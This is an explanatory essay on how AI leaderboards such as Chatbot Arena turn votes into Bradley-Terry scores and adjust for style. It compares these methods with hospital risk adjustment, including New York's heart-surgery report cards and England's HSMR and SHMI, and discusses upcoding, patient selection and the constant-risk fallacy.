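# Adjusting AI leaderboards for confounders the way hospital rankings adjust for case mix

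## How AI leaderboards and hospital rankings are made

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how well they do on a shared test. Some leaderboards use questions with known answers. Others use tasks with no answer key, such as writing essays, giving advice, coding or analyzing data, and rank the models by which answers people or other AI models prefer. A hospital ranking compares hospitals, often by the share of patients who die or have to return within some period after treatment.

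Raw scores in hospital rankings and AI leaderboards reflect more than the quality of the hospital or model. A hospital that takes very sick patients will have more deaths, even if its surgeons are good. An AI model may win votes because its answers are right, or because they are long and neatly formatted. Health statisticians have used risk adjustment for decades to correct hospital figures for differences between patients, and several AI leaderboards now correct their scores with the same family of regressions.

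### Battles and judges

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known leaderboard built on preferences. The research organization LMSYS opened it in spring 2023, and the launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. By August 2024 the public log held about 1.8 million comparisons.

A visitor to the site types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count toward the ranking if the visitor already knows the names. Each such comparison, ending in a vote, is called a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the designers preferred battles to marks out of ten because it is hard to hold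 a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

The judge is the person or AI model that compares or scores the answers. On Arena, the judge is a human visitor. Many other leaderboards use an AI model, which is far cheaper, but the choice of judge can greatly change the rankings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini-2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated leaderboard, was 79.0% under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moved it from second place to eighth.

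Human votes carry information about quality. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles again without seeing the models' names, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Arena's visitors agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of battles, depending on the expert and the pair of models, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of battles. Most of the gap between these rates came from visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

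The presentation of an answer also affects votes. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes on 12 models through a leaderboard where users supply their own data and compare two complete analyses of it. The report with more words won 68% of the time. When the researchers compared reports that were alike in other measured respects, word count was no longer clearly linked to winning, but the number of figures and tables still was. They also gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges. In 37 of these, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of those cases, compared with 68% to 78% for the AI judges. The sample is small, and the comparison favors the AI judges because their own opinions determined which report counted as more correct. Still, the result suggests that users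 don't vote on correctness alone.

### From votes to scores

The obvious way to turn votes into a ranking is to count the share of battles each model wins. The trouble is that models meet different opponents. In the results of Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna won 38.9% of its battles and MiMo V2.5 Pro won 38.1%, yet MiMo has the higher score, because on the whole it had faced stronger models. (The gap between the two scores is well within the margin of error.)

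Most such leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that turns wins and losses in battles into one strength score per AI model. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of the difference a − b. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives A 73%, and a lead of 2 gives A 88%.

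The leaderboard's operator estimates the models' strengths by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang set this out as an ordinary regression table with one row per battle and one column per model. Each row has +1 for the left-hand model, −1 for the right-hand model and 0 for every other model. The regression predicts whether the left-hand model won, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

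The regression can compare two models that were never paired in a battle. Suppose A beats B in three battles out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, and the formula multiplies them, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A and C are later paired and A wins only 80%, no three strengths fit all the results exactly. Because each model gets a single number, the regression's estimates are then a compromise. Preferences can also run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can reproduce. Kargi and Salinas count such circles among the known faults of AI judges.

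Leaderboards usually publish the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

points = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

One unit of strength is thus about 174 points. The center of the scale is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter. Sun and colleagues use 1500, and *ArtifactArena* (2026), a leaderboard for things that models build, uses 1000. A lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. In DSArena, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, which gives odds of about 2.15 to 1, so Opus should win roughly 68% of battles between the two. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 72.5 to 195.6 points, which corresponds to odds between about 1.5 to 1 and 3.1 to 1. A model 100 points ahead of another still loses more than a third of their battles, so leads that look large in a table are often modest in practice.

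The chess scale dates from Arena's first months, when it used Elo, the system chess federations use to rate players. Elo ratings change after every game and give recent games more weight, which suits players whose skill changes over time. LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most AI models stay the same after release and that it had the full record of battles, so their order did not need to matter. Arena also shows some models more often than others, especially new and leading ones. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it reweights the regression to correct the scores for this, and lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes.

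### Observed and expected deaths

Each hospital treats its own patients rather than competing head to head, and the patients differ from one hospital to another. Case mix is the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and other risks present before treatment. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) recounts that Florence Nightingale, who compared death rates among London hospitals in the nineteenth century, noted that such comparisons must take account of patients' condition on arrival. When the US government first published death rates for individual hospitals, in 1986, the providers with high rates included a hospice, and critics objected that the figures made too little allowance for how ill the patients were.

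Differences in case mix can make hospital comparisons misleading. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each treat 1,000 patients, but most of A's patients are low-risk and most of B's are high-risk.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | 800, of whom 8 die (1.0%) | 200, of whom 1 dies (0.5%) |
| High-risk patients | 200, of whom 20 die (10.0%) | 800, of whom 64 die (8.0%) |
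| All patients | 28 deaths (2.8%) | 65 deaths (6.5%) |
| Expected deaths at reference rates | 8 + 20 = 28 | 2 + 80 = 82 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.79 |

B's crude death rate is more than twice A's, yet B has a lower death rate among both low-risk and high-risk patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here only because B takes four times as many high-risk patients.

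Risk adjustment corrects a hospital's results for its case mix, usually by comparing its actual deaths with the number expected if the same patients had received average care. If 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die across all hospitals, A would be expected to have 28 deaths, and it had 28. B would be expected to have 82 deaths, 2 among low-risk patients and 80 among high-risk patients, and it had 65. The observed-to-expected ratio is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, which is 28/28 = 1.00 for A and 65/82 = 0.79 for B. B therefore had about a fifth fewer deaths than expected. Some report cards multiply the ratio by the region's average death rate to get a percentage. If that average were 4%, A's adjusted rate would be 4.0% and B's 3.2%.

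Real patients differ in many ways, so statisticians estimate each patient's risk of death with a logistic regression. They fit it to data on patients from all the hospitals, using age, diagnoses and other facts recorded on arrival. A hospital's expected number of deaths is the sum of the predicted probabilities for its own patients. In the regression that Normand and Shahian present for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts in 2002, each year of age over 65 raises the odds of death within 30 days by about 5%, so a patient of 75 has odds about 60% higher than an otherwise similar patient of 65. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, roughly triples the odds.

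The Massachusetts figures cover 4,603 operations and 101 deaths, and they show a milder version of the reversal in the invented example. Hospital 3 and Hospital 13 each had 15 deaths. Hospital 3 had the higher crude death rate, 3.94% against 3.58%, but its patients were much sicker, with an expected death rate of 2.94% against 1.91%. Dividing the crude rate by the expected rate gives about 1.3 for Hospital 3 and 1.9 for Hospital 13, so Hospital 13 comes out worse. Such ratios are less informative when the numbers are small. A new program with 26 operations had no deaths, which gave it a perfect ratio of zero, but a hospital of average quality would have had a 56% chance of the same record.

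### Confounders and mediators

The result depends on which factors the regression includes. A confounder is a factor that affects the outcome and is linked to who provides the service, but isn't caused by the provider. A patient's age is a confounder because older patients die more often and some hospitals receive more of them, but hospitals don't determine how old their patients are. Adjusting for age removes a disadvantage that hospitals with older patients would have regardless of the care they provide.

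A mediator is a factor that the provider or model produces and that in turn affects the outcome. Normand and Shahian give the example of pneumonia after an operation. Poor surgical care can cause pneumonia, which can kill the patient. If the regression includes pneumonia as a measure of how ill the patient already was, the expected number of deaths goes up, the ratio goes down, and the hospital gets credit for a complication it caused. The adjustment then removes the effect of care that the ranking was supposed to measure. This mistake is easy to make with insurance records, because they list a patient's diagnoses at discharge and often don't show which ones the patient had on arrival.

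Leaderboards have both confounders and mediators. The strength of a model's opponents is a confounder because it affects how often the model wins and varies from model to model, but the model has no influence over it. The Bradley–Terry regression already corrects for it. In a housing-price task in DSArena, the recorded reasons for one vote included the winning report's regression diagnostics and its five-fold cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fit. These checks are a mediator because the model ran them and they helped it win. Adjusting the model's score for the number of checks would penalize it for careful work.

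Leaderboards have one advantage over hospital rankings. Both models in a battle answer the same prompt and face the same judge, so a hard prompt or a harsh judge affects both, whereas no patient has the same operation at two hospitals. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, because the judges had become harder to please. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change. A leaderboard based on absolute scores would have made models tested later look worse than they were.

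Pairing does not remove differences between the answers themselves, which can vary in length, layout and tone as well as in substance. Li and colleagues give response length as an example of a confounder. Style control, the correction they built for Chatbot Arena, includes length in the regression much as a hospital ranking includes a patient's age. But age is fixed before treatment starts, while a model produces the length of its own answer, so it is an open question whether a leaderboard may treat the two alike. How well the corrections have worked in practice, in hospitals and on leaderboards, is directly relevant to that question.

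## New York's heart-surgery report cards

In coronary bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in the heart's own arteries. In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw figures showing that death rates after heart surgery had differed widely between the state's hospitals for several years. Officials could not tell how much of the difference came from case mix and how much from care, so in 1989 the health department set up a clinical registry of heart operations. Among 7,596 New Yorkers who had open-heart surgery in the first half of that year, death rates ranged from 2.2% to 14.3% across hospitals. Normand and Shahian recount this 1990 analysis by Edward Hannan and colleagues, who had not expected so wide a gap. New York was the first US state to require public reporting of heart-surgery results (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues,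 *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 2026).

The department released its first adjusted results in 1990. It gave the *New York Times* figures that identified hospitals only by number, and the names came out the next day, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac surgery reporting in NY State*. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the death rates of individual surgeons. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, write that the department fought the case because most surgeons do too few operations in a year for their death rates to mean much. The department lost, and *Newsday* published the figures in December 1991. The state's Cardiac Advisory Committee, a panel of heart specialists, responded by urging hospitals to submit data in a form that hid each surgeon's identity.

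The two sides settled in 1992, agreeing that the department would pool three years of results and name only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital. Even over 200 operations, luck can greatly affect a surgeon's death rate. If 3% of patients die under average care, an average surgeon can expect 6 deaths, but has about a 15% chance of 3 or fewer and about the same chance of 9 or more.

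### From patient records to a published rate

The method has barely any moving parts, and New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) sets it out in full. Surgery departments record about 40 risk factors for each patient, such as age and kidney failure. The department uses those that predict death to calculate each hospital's expected death rate by logistic regression. The published figure is then

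risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

In 2015, 130 of 8,356 bypass patients died in the hospital or within 30 days of surgery, a statewide rate of 1.56%. Results from four of the 38 hospitals illustrate the formula's effect.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
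| Lenox Hill | 259 | 8 | 3.09% | 1.84% | 2.61% | 1.12–5.14% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% | 1.26–4.82% |
| St. Peter's | 344 | 1 | 0.29% | 1.05% | 0.43% | 0.01–2.39% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |

Lenox Hill's observed death rate was nearly 50% higher than Buffalo General's, but so was its expected rate, so the two hospitals were about the same after adjustment. University Hospital in Brooklyn was expected to have fewer than one death but had six. It was the only one of the 38 hospitals whose interval excluded the statewide rate. St. Peter's had one death among 344 patients, which still didn't show that it was better than average. The table can therefore identify a very bad result, but it can't reliably rank the other hospitals. Chassin and colleagues complain that the first newspaper stories ranked them anyway,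 treating gaps of a few tenths of a percentage point as important.

The department fits the regression to the same patients it uses to judge the hospitals, so expected deaths across the whole state add up to observed deaths. The adjusted rates therefore compare hospitals with one another in a given period, but they can't show whether the state as a whole has improved. To measure that, an analyst has to apply one fixed set of risk weights to several years, which only works if hospitals record risk in the same way throughout.

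### The fall in deaths

New York's death rate after bypass surgery fell by 21% between 1989 and 1992, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, according to *When outcomes make headlines patient care improves*, a trade-press article citing health department reports. Hannan and colleagues argued in 1994 that the program had improved care.

The observed death rate in 1992 was 0.79 of its 1989 level, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.59 of its 1989 level. Expected deaths per patient must therefore have risen by a factor of 0.79/0.59, or about 1.34. On paper, New York's bypass patients in 1992 were about a third more likely to die than those in 1989. About half of the adjusted improvement depends on patients' risk having really risen that much.

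Publishing the report cards may have contributed little even to the unadjusted fall in deaths, because death rates after bypass surgery were falling across the country. Normand and Shahian describe a 1997 comparison by Ghali and colleagues, who found declines about as large as New York's in Massachusetts, which had no public report cards, and in northern New England, where hospitals shared their results confidentially. Peterson and colleagues (1998) reported findings more favorable to New York. They looked at Medicare patients in every state from 1987 to 1992, and only northern New England, which didn't publish its results, matched New York's combination of a large improvement and a low death rate.

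Some of the improvement was surely real. *Managed competition*, another trade-press article, describes a hospital that learned it was rushing emergency patients into surgery before stabilizing them. In 1992, 11 of its 42 emergency bypass patients died. It changed its procedures, and in 1993 none of 54 died. This is only one hospital, and a success story, but the change is too large to be luck alone. Chassin thought that publishing the data without helping the hospital analyze it would not have been enough.

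Patients choosing better hospitals explains little of the fall. Chassin and colleagues report that the share of bypass patients treated at hospitals with significantly high adjusted death rates was 8.7% in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found no link between a hospital's or surgeon's results and its later market share, even though patients who picked a top performer from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. Surgeons with the highest death rates were, however, much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) did find that, between 1991 and 1999, hospitals the state had flagged as poor performers lost some relatively healthy patients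 to competitors and later improved.

### Changing the record

A hospital can improve its adjusted rate without improving its surgery, by changing how it records risk or which patients it treats. Similarly, tuning an AI model to please voters can raise its score without making its answers more correct.

Recording more risk factors lowers a hospital's adjusted death rate because expected deaths are the denominator. If a hospital's expected deaths go up by a third and its actual deaths stay the same, its adjusted rate falls by a quarter. Upcoding lowers the rate most for conditions that weigh heavily in the regression, such as cardiogenic shock or emergency status. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld drew attention in 1995 to the rise in reported risk factors in New York, and suspicions of upcoding came up again when Medicare began to penalize hospitals for readmissions.

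The department defended its data by pointing to its audits, in which independent reviewers compare the registry with the medical records for a sample of patients from a sample of hospitals. According to Chassin and colleagues, no audit found a statistically significant difference between the expected death rates calculated from hospitals' submissions and from the audited data. This is decent evidence against the wholesale invention of risk factors, but weaker evidence about the rise after 1989, because the department ran one audit that year and no more until 1992. The audits also assume that the medical records are correct. If doctors start to look harder for lung disease and record it more often, the registry and the records will still agree, but patients will look sicker than equally ill patients did before.

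Massachusetts, which published its first report card in 2004, audited its data closely. Normand and Shahian report that three senior surgeons there reviewed 724 charts, concentrating on the entries that most affected expected deaths, and made 835 changes, each by unanimous agreement. The report card covers only bypass operations done on their own, so a surgeon who fears a bad outcome can keep a case out of the published figures by adding a trivial second procedure, such as closing a small hole between the heart's upper chambers. The reviewers looked for this too, and Massachusetts decided to count a bypass combined with that closure as an ordinary bypass.

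Hospitals could also send dying patients elsewhere. New York deals with this by counting deaths within 30 days of surgery wherever they occur. In 2015 that rule added about 25 deaths to an in-hospital count of about 105.

### Changing the patients

Audits can't detect a surgeon turning patients away, because a patient who never has the operation never enters the registry. Risk adjustment should in principle remove the temptation to avoid very sick patients, since each one adds a lot to the surgeon's expected deaths. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give several reasons why it doesn't. The most important is that doctors know things about their patients that the registry doesn't record. For example, it may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is.

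Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and each has a predicted 4% risk of death. The surgeon can tell that 20 of them are frail, with a true risk of 12%, and that the other 80 have a risk of 2%. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 4 patients should die on average, which equals the number expected from the predicted risks, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. If the surgeon refuses the 20 frail patients, expected deaths fall to 80 × 4% = 3.2, but only 80 × 2% = 1.6 patients should die on average. The ratio drops to 0.5 even though the surgeon has not improved.

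Dranove and colleagues add that weak hospitals have another reason to seek out healthy patients, because their results on easy cases look almost as good as a strong hospital's. Even if the adjustment is right on average, surgeons who do few operations may not want to risk their reputation on patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Many surgeons say they have avoided high-risk patients. In Pennsylvania, which began publishing similar figures in 1992, 63% of heart surgeons surveyed said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding surgeons for them. In New York, 62% of surgeons in a 1999 study by Burack and colleagues said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year for fear of public reporting. Surgeons in that study were more likely to refuse high-risk bypass patients than similarly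 risky patients with a tear in the aorta, for whom the state did not publish surgical results.

The evidence on where refused patients went is more mixed. Omoigui and colleagues reported in 1996 that New York sent more high-risk patients to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio after the report cards began, and that these patients had the highest expected mortality of any group referred there. Peterson and colleagues disputed this. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reported at the time that they had found no evidence in national Medicare data that access to bypass surgery had declined in New York. Both findings could be correct. A single famous clinic can receive more of a state's hardest cases without visibly changing the state's totals, so the Cleveland figures are weak evidence of how common refusals were. The total number of operations could also stay steady while surgeons replaced sick patients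 with healthier ones.

In 2006 the department began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its public reports, so that surgeons could accept them without worrying about their own figures. This excluded 610 cases, or 1% of heart operations, between 2013 and 2015.

### Following heart-attack patients instead

Most of these studies looked at people who had bypass surgery, a group that surgeons choose. Dranove and colleagues looked instead at elderly Medicare patients whom hospitals admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons don't choose this group, because a heart attack is an emergency. The report cards could still affect these patients' care, since about 16% of them had a bypass within a year in 1994.

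The data cover 1.77 million such patients across the country from 1987 to 1994. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the states with report cards to the change everywhere else over the same years. For patient outcomes, the regression is

outcome = state effect + year effect + g × patient traits + p × report card in force + error

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs national trends such as better drugs. The remaining term, p, is the effect of the report card, provided that nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. The study measured how ill patients were beforehand by their hospital spending in the previous year, which a surgeon cannot alter when filling in a form.

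That measure suggests selection. Between 1990 and 1994, prior spending by bypass patients fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed in other states. Among all heart-attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere, so the population in the two states was not getting healthier. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the registry, in which New York's bypass patients seemed to become much sicker. The years and patient groups don't match exactly, so the discrepancy doesn't prove upcoding, but it is a reason to doubt the 41%.

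The report cards raised a heart-attack patient's chance of bypass surgery by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the extra operations all went to healthier patients. Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack, had 1.5 to 1.7 points fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, from a base of 8.8%. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points, from a base of 9.4%. Their one-year death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the increase was not statistically significant in the other. Hospital spending rose by about 4% for the average patient. The one clear benefit was that the sickest patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them.

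The researchers then ran the same regression on bypass patients only. The report cards seemed to cut one-year deaths by about 1 percentage point, close to the 0.7-point fall in 30-day deaths that Peterson and colleagues had found. Among all heart-attack patients, the estimate was a rise of 0.45 points, though this was only marginally significant. So the program seemed to reduce deaths among the patients surgeons had selected and, if anything, to increase them in the wider group they could have selected from.

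The estimates of harm call for some caution. The estimated rise in heart-failure readmissions among sicker patients is larger than the estimated drop in angioplasties, so the missing procedures can't be the whole explanation. Dranove and colleagues point to the treatment delays they observed and to other, unobserved changes in practice. The study also depends on just two states. When the researchers compared them only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was no longer significant. The data end within four years of New York's first release, too early to capture much of the benefit from weak surgeons leaving or hospitals investing in better care. Leivaditis and colleagues, reviewing the literature up to 2026, credit public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes but still list the avoidance of high-risk patients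 among its drawbacks.

Dranove and colleagues suggested that states report on everyone with a given illness rather than everyone who has a given operation, since that leaves hospitals much less room to choose whom the figures cover. They did not conclude that states should stop publishing. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, using ordinary discharge records. The researchers found no robust evidence that surgeons there had shifted toward healthier patients, and heart failure after a heart attack became slightly less common.

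## England's hospital death ratios

England publishes death ratios for whole hospitals rather than for a single operation. Refusing to operate on a very sick patient does little to improve a hospital's ratio, because the patient usually counts in it with or without the operation. But the regression has to estimate the risk of death for almost everyone a hospital admits, from newborns to people with terminal cancer, using administrative records that contain little about how ill each patient was.

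### The HSMR and the SHMI

A standardised mortality ratio is the number of observed deaths divided by the number expected, often multiplied by 100 so that the average hospital scores 100. Brian Jarman and colleagues introduced the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) in 1999, in *Explaining differences in English hospital death rates using routinely collected data*. Crude death rates at English hospitals ranged from 3.4% to 13.6%, and the adjusted ratios still ranged from 53 to 137. In 2001 the health-data company Dr Foster began publishing the ratios annually, presenting them as a measure of the quality of care.

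The government introduced its own version, the summary hospital-level mortality indicator (SHMI), in October 2011, after a national review of the HSMR. The SHMI covers trusts, the National Health Service (NHS) organizations that each run one or more hospitals.

| | HSMR, as of about 2010 | SHMI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths counted | In hospital | In hospital or within 30 days of discharge |
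| Diagnosis groups | 56, with about 80% of hospital deaths | 144, covering all diagnoses |
| Adjusts for | Age, sex, emergency or planned admission, other illnesses, deprivation, earlier emergency admissions, palliative care | Age, sex, method and month of admission, other illnesses, year, and birthweight for newborns |
| Average | 100 | 1 |

Both ratios use logistic regression to calculate expected deaths, as New York does, but with a separate regression for each diagnosis group. Statisticians fit the SHMI regressions to three years of national data, according to NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026).

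The SHMI adjusts for patients' other illnesses using the Charlson index, a score that rises with the number and severity of the additional conditions on a patient's record. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (Campbell, Jacques and Fotheringham, 2012) reported that 2% of patients with a score of 0 died, compared with 15% of those who scored above 5. Death rates also differed by type of admission, at 5.5% for emergency patients and 0.8% for those with a planned admission.

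The biggest gap is severity, because the records show that a patient has heart failure but not how bad it is. The Health and Social Care Information Centre's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) reports that, given one heart-failure patient who died and one who survived, the SHMI regression assigned the higher risk to the one who died only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average across all diagnosis groups was 82%.

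The SHMI deliberately leaves out deprivation. The Centre reasoned that adjusting for it might suggest that a higher death rate among poorer patients is acceptable, and might also hide differences in care that the indicator is meant to detect. Poverty affects patients' health before they arrive, which makes it a confounder, but a hospital may also treat poorer patients worse. A regression that adjusts for deprivation can't separate these effects.

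### Comparing two ratios

Even with perfect records, two hospitals' ratios are not strictly comparable if their case mix differs. In the invented example below, the two hospitals have the same death rate as each other within each risk group. The national rates are 1% for low-risk patients and 10% for high-risk patients.

| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | 800, of whom 16 die (2%) | 200, of whom 4 die (2%) |
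| High-risk patients | 200, of whom 16 die (8%) | 800, of whom 64 die (8%) |
| Observed deaths | 32 | 68 |
| Expected deaths | 8 + 20 = 28 | 2 + 80 = 82 |
| Ratio | 114 | 83 |

A patient would do equally well at hospital C or D, yet C looks worse than average and D better. Both hospitals do poorly with low-risk patients and well with high-risk ones, but C has more low-risk patients. Each ratio compares a hospital with the national average for its own patients, so the ratios of C and D measure performance on different mixes of patients. NHS England, in *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, calls it inappropriate to rank trusts by the SHMI.

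This problem may be small in practice. In *Direct risk standardisation*, an alternative method designed to make hospitals comparable gave results very close to the SHMI's for 146 English hospitals. Differences in how hospitals keep records are a more serious worry.

### The constant-risk fallacy

Risk adjustment assumes that a risk factor has the same relation to death at every hospital. The health researcher Jon Nicholl pointed out that if this assumption is false, an adjusted comparison can be more misleading than a crude one. Relying on the assumption when it doesn't hold is called the constant-risk fallacy.

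Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Of these, 400 have a second illness, or comorbidity, that gives them a 10% risk of death, and the other 600 have a 2% risk. Expected deaths are 400 × 10% + 600 × 2% = 52, so if 52 patients die, the ratio is 100. If staff record the comorbidity for only 200 of the 400, the calculation gives the other 200 a 2% risk, and expected deaths fall to 200 × 10% + 800 × 2% = 36. The same 52 deaths then produce a ratio of 52/36 × 100 = 144, with no change in care.

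Poor recording does this only when it differs between hospitals. If every hospital had the same patients and missed half of the comorbidities, a regression fitted to those records would estimate a 4% risk for patients with no recorded comorbidity. Expected deaths would again be 200 × 10% + 800 × 4% = 52.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives a more extreme example of two identical hospitals with 1,500 deaths each. One records far fewer comorbidities, so its ratio is 202, while the other's is 100.

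The problem can occur even when records are accurate. Some hospitals admit people with minor complaints as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. If a hospital admits 100 such people and the regression gives each a 5% risk, its expected deaths rise by 5 even though none of them is in danger. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether a patient's recorded value would change at a different hospital. Age and sex would stay the same, but the Charlson score and emergency status might not. AI leaderboards can have a similar problem because the effect of style on votes differs between chat and search.

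### Four hospitals in the West Midlands

Mohammed and colleagues tested the HSMR for this fallacy at four hospitals in the West Midlands, using about 286,000 admissions between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals' ratios for the first year were 88 at University Hospital North Staffordshire, 123 at Coventry and Warwickshire, 127 at Mid Staffordshire and 143 at George Eliot Hospital.

The researchers started from the risk of death that the HSMR regression had predicted for each patient. They then fitted a new regression:

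log-odds of death = log-odds predicted by the HSMR + hospital effect + (hospital × risk factor) effect

The last term, called an interaction, is zero if the risk factor carries the risk that the HSMR assumes. For sex and deprivation it was not significantly different from zero, and for age it was tiny. It was larger for the Charlson index. At George Eliot in 2005–06, each extra point on the index raised the odds of death by 7% more than the HSMR allowed for, and at North Staffordshire a year later by 8% less. Over the six points of the index, these differences compound to odds 50% higher and 39% lower than the HSMR allowed for. The discrepancies for emergency admission were larger still, with odds of death between 38% and 355% higher than the HSMR allowed for.

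Differences in recording explain the Charlson result well. North Staffordshire had the highest average score, 1.54, while the other three hospitals were near or below 1. But its patients did not appear sicker by length of stay, share of emergency admissions or crude death rate. All four hospitals recorded more diagnoses per admission over time, and by 2007 the interaction was no longer significant.

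The evidence on emergency admissions is less clear. The share of emergency patients whose stay began and ended on the same day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%, which suggests different admission policies. But 4.6% of these patients died, so many were not there for minor complaints. The 355% figure also comes from Mid Staffordshire, where a regulator later found poor emergency care. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that an interaction can reflect real differences in care, and that no statistical method can separate this from the other explanations.

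Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied for the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, which developed the HSMR method. They agreed that poor coding affects the ratios but argued that what matters is how much, and they called the example with a ratio of 202 extreme and artificial. To measure the effect, they calculated the 2007–08 ratios with and without comorbidity. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out comorbidity changes the HSMR by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts.

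That finding is good evidence that adjusting for comorbidity seldom makes a ratio much less accurate, but it doesn't show that the adjusted ratios are right. If a hospital has very sick patients and poor records, its recorded comorbidity could look average, and its ratio would be too high with or without the adjustment.

In August 2024 NHS England withdrew the SHMI of the Royal Surrey County Hospital trust after the trust mistakenly submitted many records without any secondary diagnoses. NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2024) called the resulting values "highly misleading".

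One remedy is to adjust for measurements that don't depend on a hospital's coding habits. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* presents a regression that uses routine blood tests and vital signs. One hospital might code an unconscious stroke patient as "stroke" and another might code the same patient as "fainting", but their laboratories should get similar blood results.

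### Palliative care

Palliative care relieves symptoms in patients whom doctors don't expect to cure. A hospital that admits many dying patients will have more deaths however good it is, so there is a case for adjusting for palliative care. The HSMR did this for many years by assigning a higher predicted risk to patients with a palliative-care code.

This gave hospitals an easy way to lower their ratios. Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, for a ratio of 110. Its staff then add a palliative code to 200 more records, and each code raises that patient's predicted risk of death by 50 percentage points. Expected deaths rise to 1,100, and the ratio drops to 100.

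Another problem was that the adjustment counted a palliative care code recorded at any point in the stay. If poor treatment left a patient dying and staff then recorded palliative care, the code raised the patient's expected risk of death. The code was then a mediator, like the pneumonia after surgery that Normand and Shahian describe. Telstra Health UK, which took over the HSMR from Dr Foster, therefore discussed limiting the adjustment to codes recorded around admission.

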